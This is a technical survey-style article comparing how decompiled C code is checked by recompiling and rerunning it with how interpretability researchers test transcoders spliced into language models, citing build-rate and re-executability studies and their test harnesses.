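# Recompile-and-run tests for decompilers and splice-in tests for neural-network replacement models

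## Decompilers, replacement models and the idea of a round trip

A decompiler translates compiled machine code back into source code, usually C or something close to it, so that people can read it. Security analysts use decompilers on malware and on commercial software whose source they do not have. Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, build replacement models, which are copies of a language model with more readable components in place of some of the original ones. Decompiled code and replacement models are both reconstructions, and someone has to check whether they are right. One way to check is a round trip, which means turning the program or network into the readable form, running that form, and comparing its behaviour with the original's.

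### What compiling discards

People write programs in languages such as C, with named variables, declared types, comments, loops and functions. A processor executes only simple instructions on registers and memory addresses, so a compiler has to translate. The survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes how the compiler checks the source, converts it into an intermediate representation, optimizes that representation, emits machine instructions and links them into an executable file. The compiler drops names and comments, which the processor doesn't need. Loops and if-statements become jumps from one instruction to another, and all that remains of a record with named fields is arithmetic on addresses. Optimization can also remove the programmer's divisions between parts of the code, by copying a short function's body into every place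 that calls it or writing out the passes of a loop one after another.

*A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of `cbor_encoder_init`, a function that fills in four fields of a record. One line of the original reads `encoder->end = buffer + size`. After compilation and decompilation, the same line reads `*((_QWORD *) (a1 + 8)) = a3 + a2`, which adds the second and third arguments and stores the sum as an eight-byte value eight bytes past the address in the first. The arithmetic is the same, but the names are gone, and only some byte offsets remain of the record type. The decompiled function also returns a value, while the original returned nothing. Dramko and colleagues call such a change of meaning a correctness issue, and use the term readability issue for code that means the same but is hard to follow. A test that checked only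 the record's four fields after the call would miss the extra return value.

A decompiler has to infer information that the compiler discarded. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) describes a workflow in which a loader parses the executable file, a disassembler turns its bytes into assembly instructions, and the decompiler converts these into an intermediate form that makes every use of registers and memory explicit. Further analyses build a graph of the possible jumps, search it for loops and branches, and infer variables and types from how the instructions use each value. The last stage prints C code, with `goto` statements where no loop or branch fits.

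Much of decompilation is guesswork, as the recovery of types shows. *DeCompCert* (2026) presents a decompiler for code from the C compiler CompCert. In that code, an object in memory keeps its size in bytes but not the type of its elements, so sixteen bytes might be four integers or two pointers. The decompiler guesses an array type from the width of each memory access and the spacing of the addresses, and uses a plain array of bytes when these suggest nothing better. A wrong guess can lead it to reject a candidate, but cannot make an accepted reconstruction unsound. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) point out in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* that widely used decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays mark what they cannot resolve with placeholder types such as `undefined4` and synthetic names such as `uVar1`. Newer decompilers built on large language models (LLMs) instead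 write clean, idiomatic C, in which an invented field or constant looks just like a recovered one.

A decompiler cannot recover the original source text with certainty, because many different source texts can compile to the same machine code. *SoK* (2026), a systematization of research on source code recovery with language models, therefore defines the practical goal as readable code that is functionally equivalent to the original. The natural way to check functional equivalence is to run the decompiled code. However, *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 studies that propose or modify a decompilation method based on machine learning, and found that 89 supported their claims by matching the output item by item against a reference, while far fewer ran the code.

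### Inside a transformer

Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares neural networks with compiled programs. A network's parameters, the numbers learned in training, correspond to the program binary. Its architecture corresponds to the processor, and its activations, the numbers it computes for a given input, correspond to the memory of a running program. Just as a reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables before the instructions make sense, an interpretability researcher has to divide activations into parts that each mean something on their own.

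Olah himself raises a limit of this comparison in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Training goes straight from an objective to parameters, with nothing like source code in between. Researchers testing a decompiler can compile a program whose source they know and check the decompiler's output against that source, but nobody has an equivalent reference for a trained language model.

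Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a list of numbers, for each of them. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream on entry to layer $\ell$,

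$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The formulas omit normalization steps that rescale the vectors. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mix of what their vectors carry. The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size:

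$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$ is the activation of one neuron. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since the layers only add to the vector, its final value is the sum of the token's initial vector and the contributions of the attention and MLP layers. A researcher can therefore replace one layer's contribution with another vector, and the rest of the model will still run.

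Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes a neuron a worse counterpart of a variable than it first appears. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Whatever the cause, a list of active neurons does not explain well what a model is doing.

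### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to imitate one MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A row of $W_{enc}$ determines how strongly the feature responds to $x$, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the vector that the feature contributes to the output. In form this is just another MLP layer. What sets it apart is its width, since $z$ usually has far more entries than $x$, and its training loss:

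$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the transcoder's output and the true output. The right-hand term adds up the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a given gain in sparsity.

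A few specialized features are often easier to interpret than many mixed neurons. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature that responds most to the endings of mainly Polish surnames, such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". They also inspected 50 random features of a transcoder for the small open model Pythia-410M, mixed with features from a competing method without knowing which were which. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features, a possible pattern in eight and no pattern in one. They judged each feature by the passages that activate it most, which are weak evidence of what it does elsewhere. A transcoder is also readable in a weaker sense than C source, because people have to label its parts afterwards.

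Separate transcoders at each layer have a drawback that *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains: a feature that matters at several layers tends to turn up as a fresh copy in each. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids the copies, because a feature in it can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of all later ones. The method comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ for the feature activations there, and $\hat y^\ell$ for the estimate of the true MLP output $y^\ell$, the encoder and decoder are

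$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values as they are. The matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ holds what the features at layer $\ell'$ contribute at layer $\ell$, so each pair of layers needs its own decoder. The small model on which Ameisen and colleagues developed the method has 17 MLP layers, which makes 153 decoders. All parts train together on the loss

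$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of features per layer, $c$ a constant, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ strung together. Reconstruction error enters as before, now summed over layers. The sparsity penalty has changed. Because $\tanh$ levels off at 1, a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty comes closer to a count of active features. The factor $\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ closes a loophole: without it, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would lower the penalty and leave the output unchanged. The CLTs for the small model had between 300,000 and 10 million features, of which on the order of a hundred are active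 at any one token.

Splicing a transcoder into a model means replacing an MLP layer's output with the transcoder's output during a forward pass, the computation that turns text into a prediction. Doing this at every MLP layer gives a full replacement model, which keeps the original model's attention layers.

### One scheme, two settings

Tests of decompiled programs and spliced models both involve an original P, a readable reconstruction R, a way to run R, a set T of test inputs, and a comparison of what P and R do on T.

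| | Decompiled program | Spliced transcoder or CLT |
|---|---|---|
| P | A compiled function or program | A language model |
| R | Source code, usually C | The same model with substitutes for one or more MLP layers |
| Running R | Compile it, link it, call it from a test harness | An ordinary forward pass |
| T | Arguments, files and other program inputs | Text |
| Comparison | Return values, memory contents, crashes | Next-token predictions, or the loss on the text |
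| Aim | Equality on every input | A small average difference |

Liu and colleagues compile a C function, decompile it, recompile the result, run the original and recompiled versions on the same inputs, and compare the return values, the bytes written and the global variables. Dunefsky and colleagues measure how well a language model predicts text, splice in a transcoder, and measure again.

At least one project belongs to both settings. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, turn small transformers into programs in a variant of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They begin with a translation that is exact if the normalization steps behave linearly, but whose size grows exponentially with the model's. Then they prune the program and replace learned components with simple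 ready-made ones, as long as its predictions stay close to the model's. The program passes if it makes the same prediction as the model at every position that counted in training on at least 90% of inputs, so the standard is approximate agreement even though R is a full program. Decompilation often produced a short, legible program for models that still worked on inputs longer than those in their training, and failed for models that did not.

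That standard would not suit decompiled C. A compiled function has a definite result for each valid input, and a reconstruction that returns something else is wrong for that input. A transcoder is approximate by design, since its loss trades accuracy for sparsity and training will normally leave some error. Its score is a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide how much error is tolerable.

Getting R to run is also harder for decompilers than for replacement models. Decompiled source must first compile, and the compiler will reject it over an undeclared type such as `undefined4`. A transcoder takes in and returns vectors of the right size, so it runs immediately, even if it is untrained and its weights are random. We therefore learn a little when decompiled code compiles, but nothing from the mere fact that a spliced model produces output.

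"R runs" is the weakest of three claims that a round trip might seem to support. A stronger claim is that R behaves like P on T, but this covers only what T tests. Liu and colleagues describe `decode6`, a function from a standard test collection that maps an index into bands of six columns, with a narrower band at the end. Two LLM-based decompilers produced versions that compiled and passed all ten of the collection's tests, none of which checks the last band. On 100 generated inputs, they agreed with the original on 70 and 66. The raw output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays agreed on all 100.

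The strongest claim is that R works the way P works. Matching behaviour on every possible input would not prove this, because two functions can sort a list by different methods and always return the same result. A difference in method doesn't matter to someone who only needs lost software to run again, but it matters to an interpretability researcher, who uses the replacement model to learn how the original arrives at its output. Ameisen and colleagues can correct a replacement model until it reproduces the original's output exactly on a given prompt, but they warn that the two may still use different mechanisms. They call agreement in mechanism "mechanistic faithfulness", and they test it by disturbing both models in the same way and comparing how each responds.

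## Recompilability: does the decompiled code build?

A build has several stages, each of which can fail for its own reasons, and studies differ in how many stages decompiled code must pass to count as recompilable.

### What each build stage checks

A C compiler first parses the text, grouping it into expressions, statements and functions according to the grammar of C. It then checks that every variable and type has a declaration and that every operation suits its operands. If the code passes, the compiler writes an object file of machine code. This file usually cannot run on its own, because it may call functions defined in other files. The compiler records the names of those functions and leaves their addresses blank. The linker fills in the addresses from other object files and libraries, and fails if it cannot find one of the names.

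Suppose the original program contained this function, which counts the entries of an array that exceed a limit:

```c
int count_above(const int *a, int n, int limit) {
    int c = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] > limit) c++;
    return c;
}
```

A decompiler could get it wrong in ways that surface at different stages, or at none.

| Fault in the decompiled version | Result |
|---|---|
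| The semicolon after `c++` is missing | Parsing fails |
| `int c` has become `undefined4 c`, and nothing defines `undefined4` | The check of names and types fails |
| `a` has become a plain integer, so `a[i]` has no meaning | The check of names and types fails |
| The comparison has become a call to `FUN_00401136`, which the code declares but never defines | The object file builds, linking fails |
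| `a[i] > limit` has become `a[i] >= limit` | Everything builds |
| `int c = 0` has become `int c = 1` | Everything builds |

The last two faults go undetected because a build uses only the decompiled source, not the original binary. Any legal program will build, including one that counts the wrong entries. In C, the linker doesn't catch mismatched argument types, because it matches functions only by name.

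The stage at which a fault appears also depends on the compiler. GCC versions before 14 only warn about a call to an undeclared function, so the object file builds and the failure comes at linking. GCC 14 and later treat the call as an error by default.

*WADEC* (She, Zhao and Wang, 2024) measured parsing separately from the rest of the build. Its decompiler is a fine-tuned language model that translates WebAssembly, a compact binary format that web browsers run, into C. On a test set of 3,977 C files, 89% of the decompiled code was syntactically complete, but only 52% recompiled, 44% ran and 27% produced the same output as the original. One broken function can stop a whole file from compiling but lowers the syntax figure only slightly, because that figure is a share of the code rather than of the files.

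### From object file to passing tests

*HELIOS* (Achamyeleh, Thomare and Al Faruque, 2026) reports separate rates for compiling, linking and passing tests. The system gives a general-purpose language model Ghidra's raw output, a text description of which blocks of the function can jump to which others, and some rules for using that description. One rule requires every branch in the new code to correspond to a branch in the description. If the new code does not build, the model gets the compiler's error messages and one more attempt.

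The test programs are C versions of HumanEval, a set of short, self-contained programming problems with unit tests. The table gives average percentages for code compiled for 64-bit x86 processors at three optimization levels. Every rate is a share of all functions, so the columns are comparable.

| Method | Compiles to an object file | Links | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, decompiler output only | 71.4 | 67.1 | 58.0 |
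| GPT-4.1 Mini with HELIOS | 89.6 | 67.3 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with HELIOS and compiler feedback | 96.5 | 82.3 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, decompiler output only | 45.0 | 44.1 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with HELIOS and compiler feedback | 94.9 | 71.7 | 53.2 |
| Nova 6.7B, a model fine-tuned for decompilation | 67.2 | 37.5 | 3.2 |

With HELIOS and feedback, GPT-4.1 Mini produced code that almost always compiled, but more than two in five functions failed to link or failed a test. The gap between compiling and passing was wider for heavily optimized binaries. At the highest optimization level, 97.1% of functions compiled, 69.3% linked and 46.0% passed their tests.

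For GPT-4.1 Mini, a higher compile rate did not bring more correct programs. Compared with plain prompting, HELIOS with feedback raised the share that compiled by 25 points and the share that linked by 15, but the share that passed fell by two. In their abstract, Achamyeleh and colleagues report a gain in correctness of up to 5.6 points over text-only prompting. For GPT-4.1 Mini, 5.6 points is the difference between HELIOS without feedback and HELIOS with it, and both pass rates are below the 58.0% from plain prompting. They suspect that 58.0% is inflated because the model saw some of these problems in training. But its pass rate also fell slightly on 32-bit ARM, MIPS and x86, where they consider memorization less likely to help. Gemini's pass rate rose by 15 points, so build rates and correctness can improve together.

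Nova is the extreme case, with two thirds of its functions compiling and almost none passing. The set-up may partly explain this, since Nova's developers reported a 34% pass rate with different preprocessing and sampling. Small gaps between the columns may also be unreliable. For Gemini without HELIOS at the highest optimization level, Achamyeleh and colleagues report that 26.2% of functions compiled and 30.7% linked, which is impossible if only compiled functions go on to the linker.

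### Why raw decompiler output does not build

Decompiler output is mostly meant for human readers, who can skip over an undefined type or a missing declaration that would cause a compilation error. In *DecLLM*, Wong, Wu and colleagues (2025) compiled 100 C and C++ programs from the programming contest Google Code Jam, decompiled them with IDA Pro, the commercial tool that includes Hex-Rays, and applied an existing set of hand-written repair rules. Only nine programs built, and the other 91 produced 2,677 compilation errors.

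Some errors came from calls that did not match the library function they named. Others came from wrongly inferred types, such as when a constant array of integers became a single unsigned number. Still others occurred because the decompiler matches machine code against templates, and some ways of loading registers fit the wrong template.

Rules can fix the regular cases. For example, a header that defines `undefined4` as a four-byte integer removes every error about that name. But a header cannot supply a record layout that the decompiler did not recover, and such gaps are common in larger programs. In two collections of more realistic binaries, 58% of the error messages were about records.

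Decompilers sometimes mistake data for an address. In one program, Wong and colleagues found a reference to a nonexistent variable, `loc_632D`. The original code had passed the string "-c" to a function. The two characters have the hexadecimal codes 2D and 63, which the processor, reading the low byte first, would interpret as the number 632D. According to She and colleagues, Ghidra's WebAssembly plugin also mishandled strings, replacing them with placeholders that it never defined, and it renamed the main function. Less than 1% of its output recompiled, and those programs were very simple and contained no strings.

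### Repair loops

People can repair decompiled code by hand, but Wong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experienced analysts needed between 90 minutes and eight hours. Their system, DecLLM, uses a language model instead. It compiles the code and, if compilation fails, sends the source and error messages to the model, which returns a new version. DecLLM makes up to 15 attempts.

Models often respond to an error by deleting the code that causes it. DecLLM therefore checks after each failed attempt whether a function has lost its body, and if so restores the body. It caught 696 such deletions in 300 contest programs. In a simpler loop without the check, no program recovered once the model had removed functions from it.

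When the code compiles, DecLLM runs it on test inputs with AddressSanitizer, which detects invalid uses of memory. If AddressSanitizer reports an error, the model receives the error type and the statement responsible. If the program runs but prints the wrong result, the model receives the input, the expected output and the actual output. Finally, a fuzzer automatically generates new inputs to search for further differences from the original binary.

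Wong and colleagues used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They summarize their results as a recompilation success rate of about 70%, the share of previously unbuildable outputs that now build. This figure combines two measures. For the contest programs, success meant passing every test, and the rates were 74% with GPT-3.5 and 78.3% with GPT-4, against 8% for the hand-written rules and 45% for the simpler loop. For GNU Coreutils, a collection of 108 basic Unix commands, they also counted programs that merely built. None built with the hand-written rules. After repair with GPT-4, 76 built, of which 60 worked fully, 13 crashed and three misbehaved. With GPT-3.5, 69 built and 52 worked.

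GPT-4 repaired 59 of the 60 shortest contest programs but only 30 of the 60 longest. The experiments limited input and output to 4,096 tokens combined, so newer models might do better on long programs. Other failures start in the decompiler. Of the 32 Coreutils programs that GPT-4 could not rebuild, ten failed because the decompiler confused data with addresses. The same confusion caused the errors in every program that built but still crashed or misbehaved. Wrongly inferred buffer sizes were another frequent cause of failure.

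Some compiler messages are also misleading. If the word `struct` is missing before `sigaction`, the compiler reports a missing semicolon. A programmer would soon see the real cause, but DecLLM fixed only 11% of such cases. Type errors led to a worse problem, because the models often silenced them with a cast, which tells the compiler to treat a value as a different type. The code then compiled but corrupted memory when it ran, so an error the compiler had reported became one that only a good test would find. Such casts caused about four fifths of the memory errors in the contest programs that DecLLM could not fix.

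A pass after repair tests the decompiler and the language model together. The model might have rewritten a function that the decompiler got wrong, or reproduced a similar program from its training data. DecLLM also gives the model the expected outputs of the same tests that later decide success, so the model could write code that works only for those inputs. The fuzzer found just three further discrepancies in the contest programs, which suggests that such code was rare. Even so, judging the decompiler also requires the success rate before repair.

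The objection matters less to someone who just needs a working program than to a security analyst, because a loop that removes memory errors may also remove the vulnerability the analyst is looking for. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and tested for it on 600 small programs, half of them with known vulnerabilities. DecLLM rebuilt all but 13, and the researchers confirmed that the flaws in the vulnerable ones could still be triggered, so repair had not removed them, at least in these small test programs. CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for vulnerabilities, found 100 in the original source and 69 of these in the rebuilt code. It found the other 31 after the researchers adjusted its search patterns, some of which relied on names that compilation erases.

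### What studies count as recompilable

In their August 2026 review of 66 decompilation studies, Abusabha and Hwang define recompilability as whether a standard compiler accepts the decompiled code without manual repair. They list three measures: the share of outputs that compile, success across several compiler configurations, and the share of outputs that a repair method fixes. FoxDec's developers, who built the decompiler around formally verified steps, compiled its output with different compilers, versions and optimization levels. A single compile rate does not show how results vary across these settings.

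Abusabha and Hwang list DecLLM among the systems that report compilation success, but Wong and colleagues use a much stricter definition. For them, a decompiler is recompilable if the rebuilt program behaves equivalently to the original from every state and on every input. No finite set of tests can establish that, so in practice they fall back on test suites and fuzzing. The sources compared here therefore use related words for quite different achievements:

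| Study | Unit | Help before the final build | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achamyeleh and colleagues | One function | At most one round of compiler errors | An object file; linking counted separately |
| She and colleagues | A C file | No repair | Compilation to WebAssembly; running and matching output counted separately |
| Wong and colleagues, contest programs | A whole program | Up to 15 model attempts with compiler and test feedback | Passing all tests |
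| Wong and colleagues, Coreutils | A whole program, repaired function by function | Up to 15 model attempts per function | Building; correct working counted separately |

A rate of 70% in one row cannot be compared with 70% in another, partly because the code surrounding a function also affects whether it builds. Abusabha and Hwang describe several studies that put recovered functions back into the original source before running its tests. That source can supply declarations and helper functions that an isolated function would lack.

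Requiring a build also limits which code can be evaluated, because a function that fails to compile never reaches the behavioural tests. The D-Helix system addresses this by repairing and recompiling the decompiler's output before comparing it with the original. Cao and colleagues instead compare abstract descriptions of what the original and decompiled code compute, which avoids recompilation but works only with specially generated test programs.

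### Why splicing has no equivalent

A spliced transcoder runs even with random weights, as long as its dimensions match. If a layer works with vectors of 768 numbers and the transcoder returns vectors of 512, the addition to the residual stream fails. But a researcher could load the transcoder for layer 3 into layer 9 by mistake and get no error, since both layers normally take and return vectors of the same size. Similarly, `count_above` builds despite its wrong comparison.

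When decompiled code fails to build, the compiler's error messages point to a line or a missing name before anyone has written a test. DecLLM's first phase depends on these messages. Splicing a transcoder into a model produces no comparable messages, and even a large change in the model's predictions does not show which part of the transcoder is at fault.

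## Re-executability: does the rebuilt program behave the same?

Once decompiled code builds, researchers can run it and compare its behaviour with the original's. Tan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Decompile-Bench*, call a decompiled function $d$ re-executable if it gives the same output as the original function $s$ on every input $x$ in the set $X$ of all possible inputs:

$$\mathrm{ReExe}_s(d) \iff \forall x \in X,\; s(x) = d(x).$$

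Nobody can check this by running the code. A function of two 32-bit integers already has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, about 18 quintillion. In practice, Tan and colleagues replace $X$ with a finite set of unit tests $T$, and count $d$ as re-executable if it agrees with $s$ on all of them. A decompiler's score is the share of functions that pass, which *CoDe-R* (2026) writes as

$$R_{\text{re-exec}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{Exec}(C_i, T_i)\big),$$

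where $N$ is the number of functions, $C_i$ is the decompiled code for function $i$, and $T_i$ is its set of tests. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the code compiles and passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Code that fails to compile therefore counts the same as code that runs and returns one wrong result.

Whether a wrong function passes depends on the tests. *AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that takes a number n and returns n integers, starting from n and increasing by two. A language model's first attempt at decompiling it compiled, but used `(i + 1) * 2 + size` instead of `i * 2 + size`. For n = 3, it returned 3, 7, 9 instead of 3, 5, 7. For n = 1, the formula is never used and both versions return only 1, so the wrong version would pass a test set containing only n = 1.

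Proofs and symbolic analysis can cover far more inputs than tests. *DeCompCert* relies on a validator with a soundness proof, and uses tests only to measure coverage. D-Helix compares symbolic models of the original and recompiled code, each of which describes many inputs at once. It reported 4,515 incorrect functions among 93,000 outputs from Ghidra and angr, an open-source framework for analysing binaries. But the number of paths through a realistic program grows too fast for a symbolic tool to follow them all, which is one reason researchers still rely on tests.

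### From Java test suites to HumanEval in C

In an early large comparison of this kind, *The Strengths and Behavioral Quirks of Java Bytecode Decompilers* (2019), Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues ran eight decompilers on 2,041 classes from 14 open-source projects, recompiled the results, and reran the projects' test suites. The best decompiler produced syntactically correct code for 84% of the classes and code that behaved the same under the tests for 78%. Java is easier to decompile than C because compiled Java keeps the names and types of fields and methods.

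In *How Far We Have Come* (2020), Zhibo Liu and Shuai Wang generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith, then compiled, decompiled and recompiled them. They ran the original and recompiled versions and compared checksums of the global variables. The original's checksum is the expected result, so nobody has to write tests by hand. In *DecompileBench* (2025), Gao, Cui and colleagues object that random programs may be too simple to represent real software.

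LLM-based decompilers brought a third kind of test. *LLM4Decompile* (Hanzhuo Tan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Decompile-Eval, which contains C versions of the 164 HumanEval problems and their tests. The researchers compile each solution at four optimization levels, from `-O0` (no optimization) to `-O3` (the most aggressive), which gives 656 binaries. They decompile each binary and run the problem's tests on the result.

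In *Decompile-Bench*, Tan and colleagues add about 60,000 functions from 121 recent GitHub repositories and C versions of MBPP, a larger set of short Python problems. They chose recent repositories to reduce the chance that a model had seen the code in training. They also provide two million pairs of binary and source functions for training decompilers, and report that fine-tuning on these raised re-executability by 20% over earlier training sets. They acknowledge that contest problems mostly use simple types such as `int` and `float`, while real programs define many of their own.

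### Current scores, and why they disagree

Liu, Sun and colleagues report some of the highest recent scores on HumanEval and MBPP. Their decompiler, AutoDecompiler, is a language model that can revise its first attempt twice, using compiler errors, crash reports and failed tests. The table shows average re-executability across the two benchmarks. Some methods start from assembly code, and others from pseudocode, the C-like output of a traditional decompiler.

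| Method | Starts from | Re-executability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDecompiler, 6.7B | Pseudocode | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 in a coding agent | Pseudocode | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Pseudocode | 66.3 |
| SK2Decompile, 6.7B | Pseudocode | 64.3 |
| AutoDecompiler, 6.7B | Assembly | 72.9 |
| GPT-5.6 in a coding agent | Assembly | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | Assembly | 57.9 |
| IDA Pro, raw output | Binary | 14.9 |
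| Ghidra, raw output | Binary | 11.9 |

Liu and colleagues, who reported the `decode6` example, found that raw decompiler output passed the tests shipped with HumanEval more often than output from language models. The pass rates were 81% of functions for Ghidra and 86% for Hex-Rays, compared with 50% for SK2Decompile and only 1% for AutoDecompiler. This is nearly the reverse of the figures above, in which raw output almost never works and language models repair most of it.

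Much of AutoDecompiler's drop comes from code that fails to compile, before any test runs. Its code compiled in 91% of cases in its developers' evaluation from assembly, but in only 8% to 25% across the four collections that Liu and colleagues used. Whether raw decompiler output compiles also depends heavily on the build set-up, such as whether a header defines `undefined4`. Differences in what each harness supplies could therefore explain a large part of the disagreement, but the published figures are not enough to tell. Until someone runs both harnesses on the same outputs, neither ranking should count as a general ranking of decompilers.

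Liu, Sun and colleagues also use test results to train their model. The largest component of the reward is −1 for code that fails to compile, −0.6 for a crash or timeout, −0.3 for a wrong result and 1 for passing every test. Smaller components reward resemblance to the original source. The reward favors working code, but its main component gives the same score to a correct function and one that is wrong only on untested inputs.

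### What a harness compares

The simplest harness calls a function and checks what it returns. This is enough for many HumanEval problems, but plenty of C functions produce their results by changing memory. For example, `cbor_encoder_init` fills in a record, so a harness has to inspect the record afterwards. ExeBench, a large collection of C functions with input-output pairs, makes this possible. The harness described in *Decaf* (2026) links the recompiled function with a wrapper, runs the tests, and checks both the outputs and the side effects on the program's state.

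Liu and colleagues go further by generating new inputs. Their system, Decompile-Diverge, runs a fuzzer on the original function for up to ten minutes to collect inputs that reach different parts of it. It then runs both versions on those inputs and checks for crashes, hangs and different results. The comparison leaves out the heap, the stack and the registers, because recompiling can change their layout. A match therefore means only that the two versions agreed on these inputs and on the state that was compared, and Liu and colleagues treat their match rates as upper bounds.

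Three of the four established collections come with tests. In these three, 12,133 decompiled functions passed every shipped test, but 4.9% of them behaved differently from the original on at least one fuzzed input. In 77% of those cases, the function gave a different result without crashing. Fuzzing also missed some errors. Of the 15,379 functions checked both ways, 1.2% failed a shipped test but matched the original on every fuzzed input.

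The harness has a larger effect on real code. On 291 functions from GitHub libraries, the language model LLM4Decompile, which rewrites Ghidra's output, raised the share that built from 75% to 90% but lowered the share that matched the original on every input from 74% to 62%. Measured by recompilability alone, the rewriting would look like an improvement. DeGPT, which edits Ghidra's code in place, had results close to Ghidra's, with 74% building and 69% matching when Liu and colleagues ran it with a newer language model.

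Liu and colleagues trace many of the differences to code that the models invented. Among GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with an invented field, type or called function behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the rest. The models might both invent code and make other mistakes more often on difficult functions, so the association does not prove that the inventions caused the errors, though the gap persisted among functions of similar length.

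A harness may also need to check that the rebuilt program still crashes where the original does. Liu and colleagues decompiled 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and ran them on inputs that crash the original. Of the 183 that built after LLM4Decompile rewrote them, 25 no longer crashed, so an analyst could miss the flaw. Wong and colleagues tested for the same risk in DecLLM. Only 85 functions built from raw Ghidra output, but all of them still crashed.

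A harness that tests a whole command-line program can check the program's ordinary outputs. *Recompilation Is Not Enough* (2026) repairs decompiled Coreutils commands one at a time, and accepts a result only if it builds and passes both tests from the official Coreutils suite and some smoke checks. A command that builds may still parse its options differently, print different bytes or return a different exit status. Other programs use the exit status to check whether the command succeeded, so a wrong status can break a script even when the printed text is right.

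Some methods compare what happens during a run as well as its result. Abusabha and Hwang describe two. One checks whether the recompiled program takes the expected path through the original's control flow. The other, DiscScope, symbolically executes both programs in parallel and compares their intermediate states.

| Harness | What runs | Inputs | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and MBPP in C | One function | Hand-written tests | Expected results |
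| ExeBench | One function in a wrapper | Shipped input-output pairs | Outputs and side effects on program state |
| Decompile-Diverge | One function in a generated driver | Fuzzed inputs | Return values, bytes written, globals, crashes and hangs |
| *Recompilation Is Not Enough* | A rebuilt Coreutils command | Official tests and smoke checks | Command-line behaviour |
| DecompileBench | The original program with one function replaced | Seed inputs for fuzzing | Branches taken throughout the program |
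| DeBench | A rebuilt program | Built-in test drivers | Printed output, plus register values at function calls |

### One decompiled function inside the original program

DecompileBench (unrelated to *Decompile-Bench*) puts a single decompiled function back into the original program, which makes it the closest software counterpart of a splice. Gao and colleagues took 23,400 functions from 130 open-source programs in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes such software. They selected functions that run on the programs' seed inputs, compiled each one separately, decompiled it, and tried to recompile the result as a shared library, a file of code that a program can load while it runs.

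A jump to the replacement function overwrites the first instructions of the original. The rest of the program stays where it was in memory. If the replacement calls another function in the program, the harness directs the call to the original version of that function. A failure is therefore more likely to come from the replacement than from errors elsewhere in the decompiled program.

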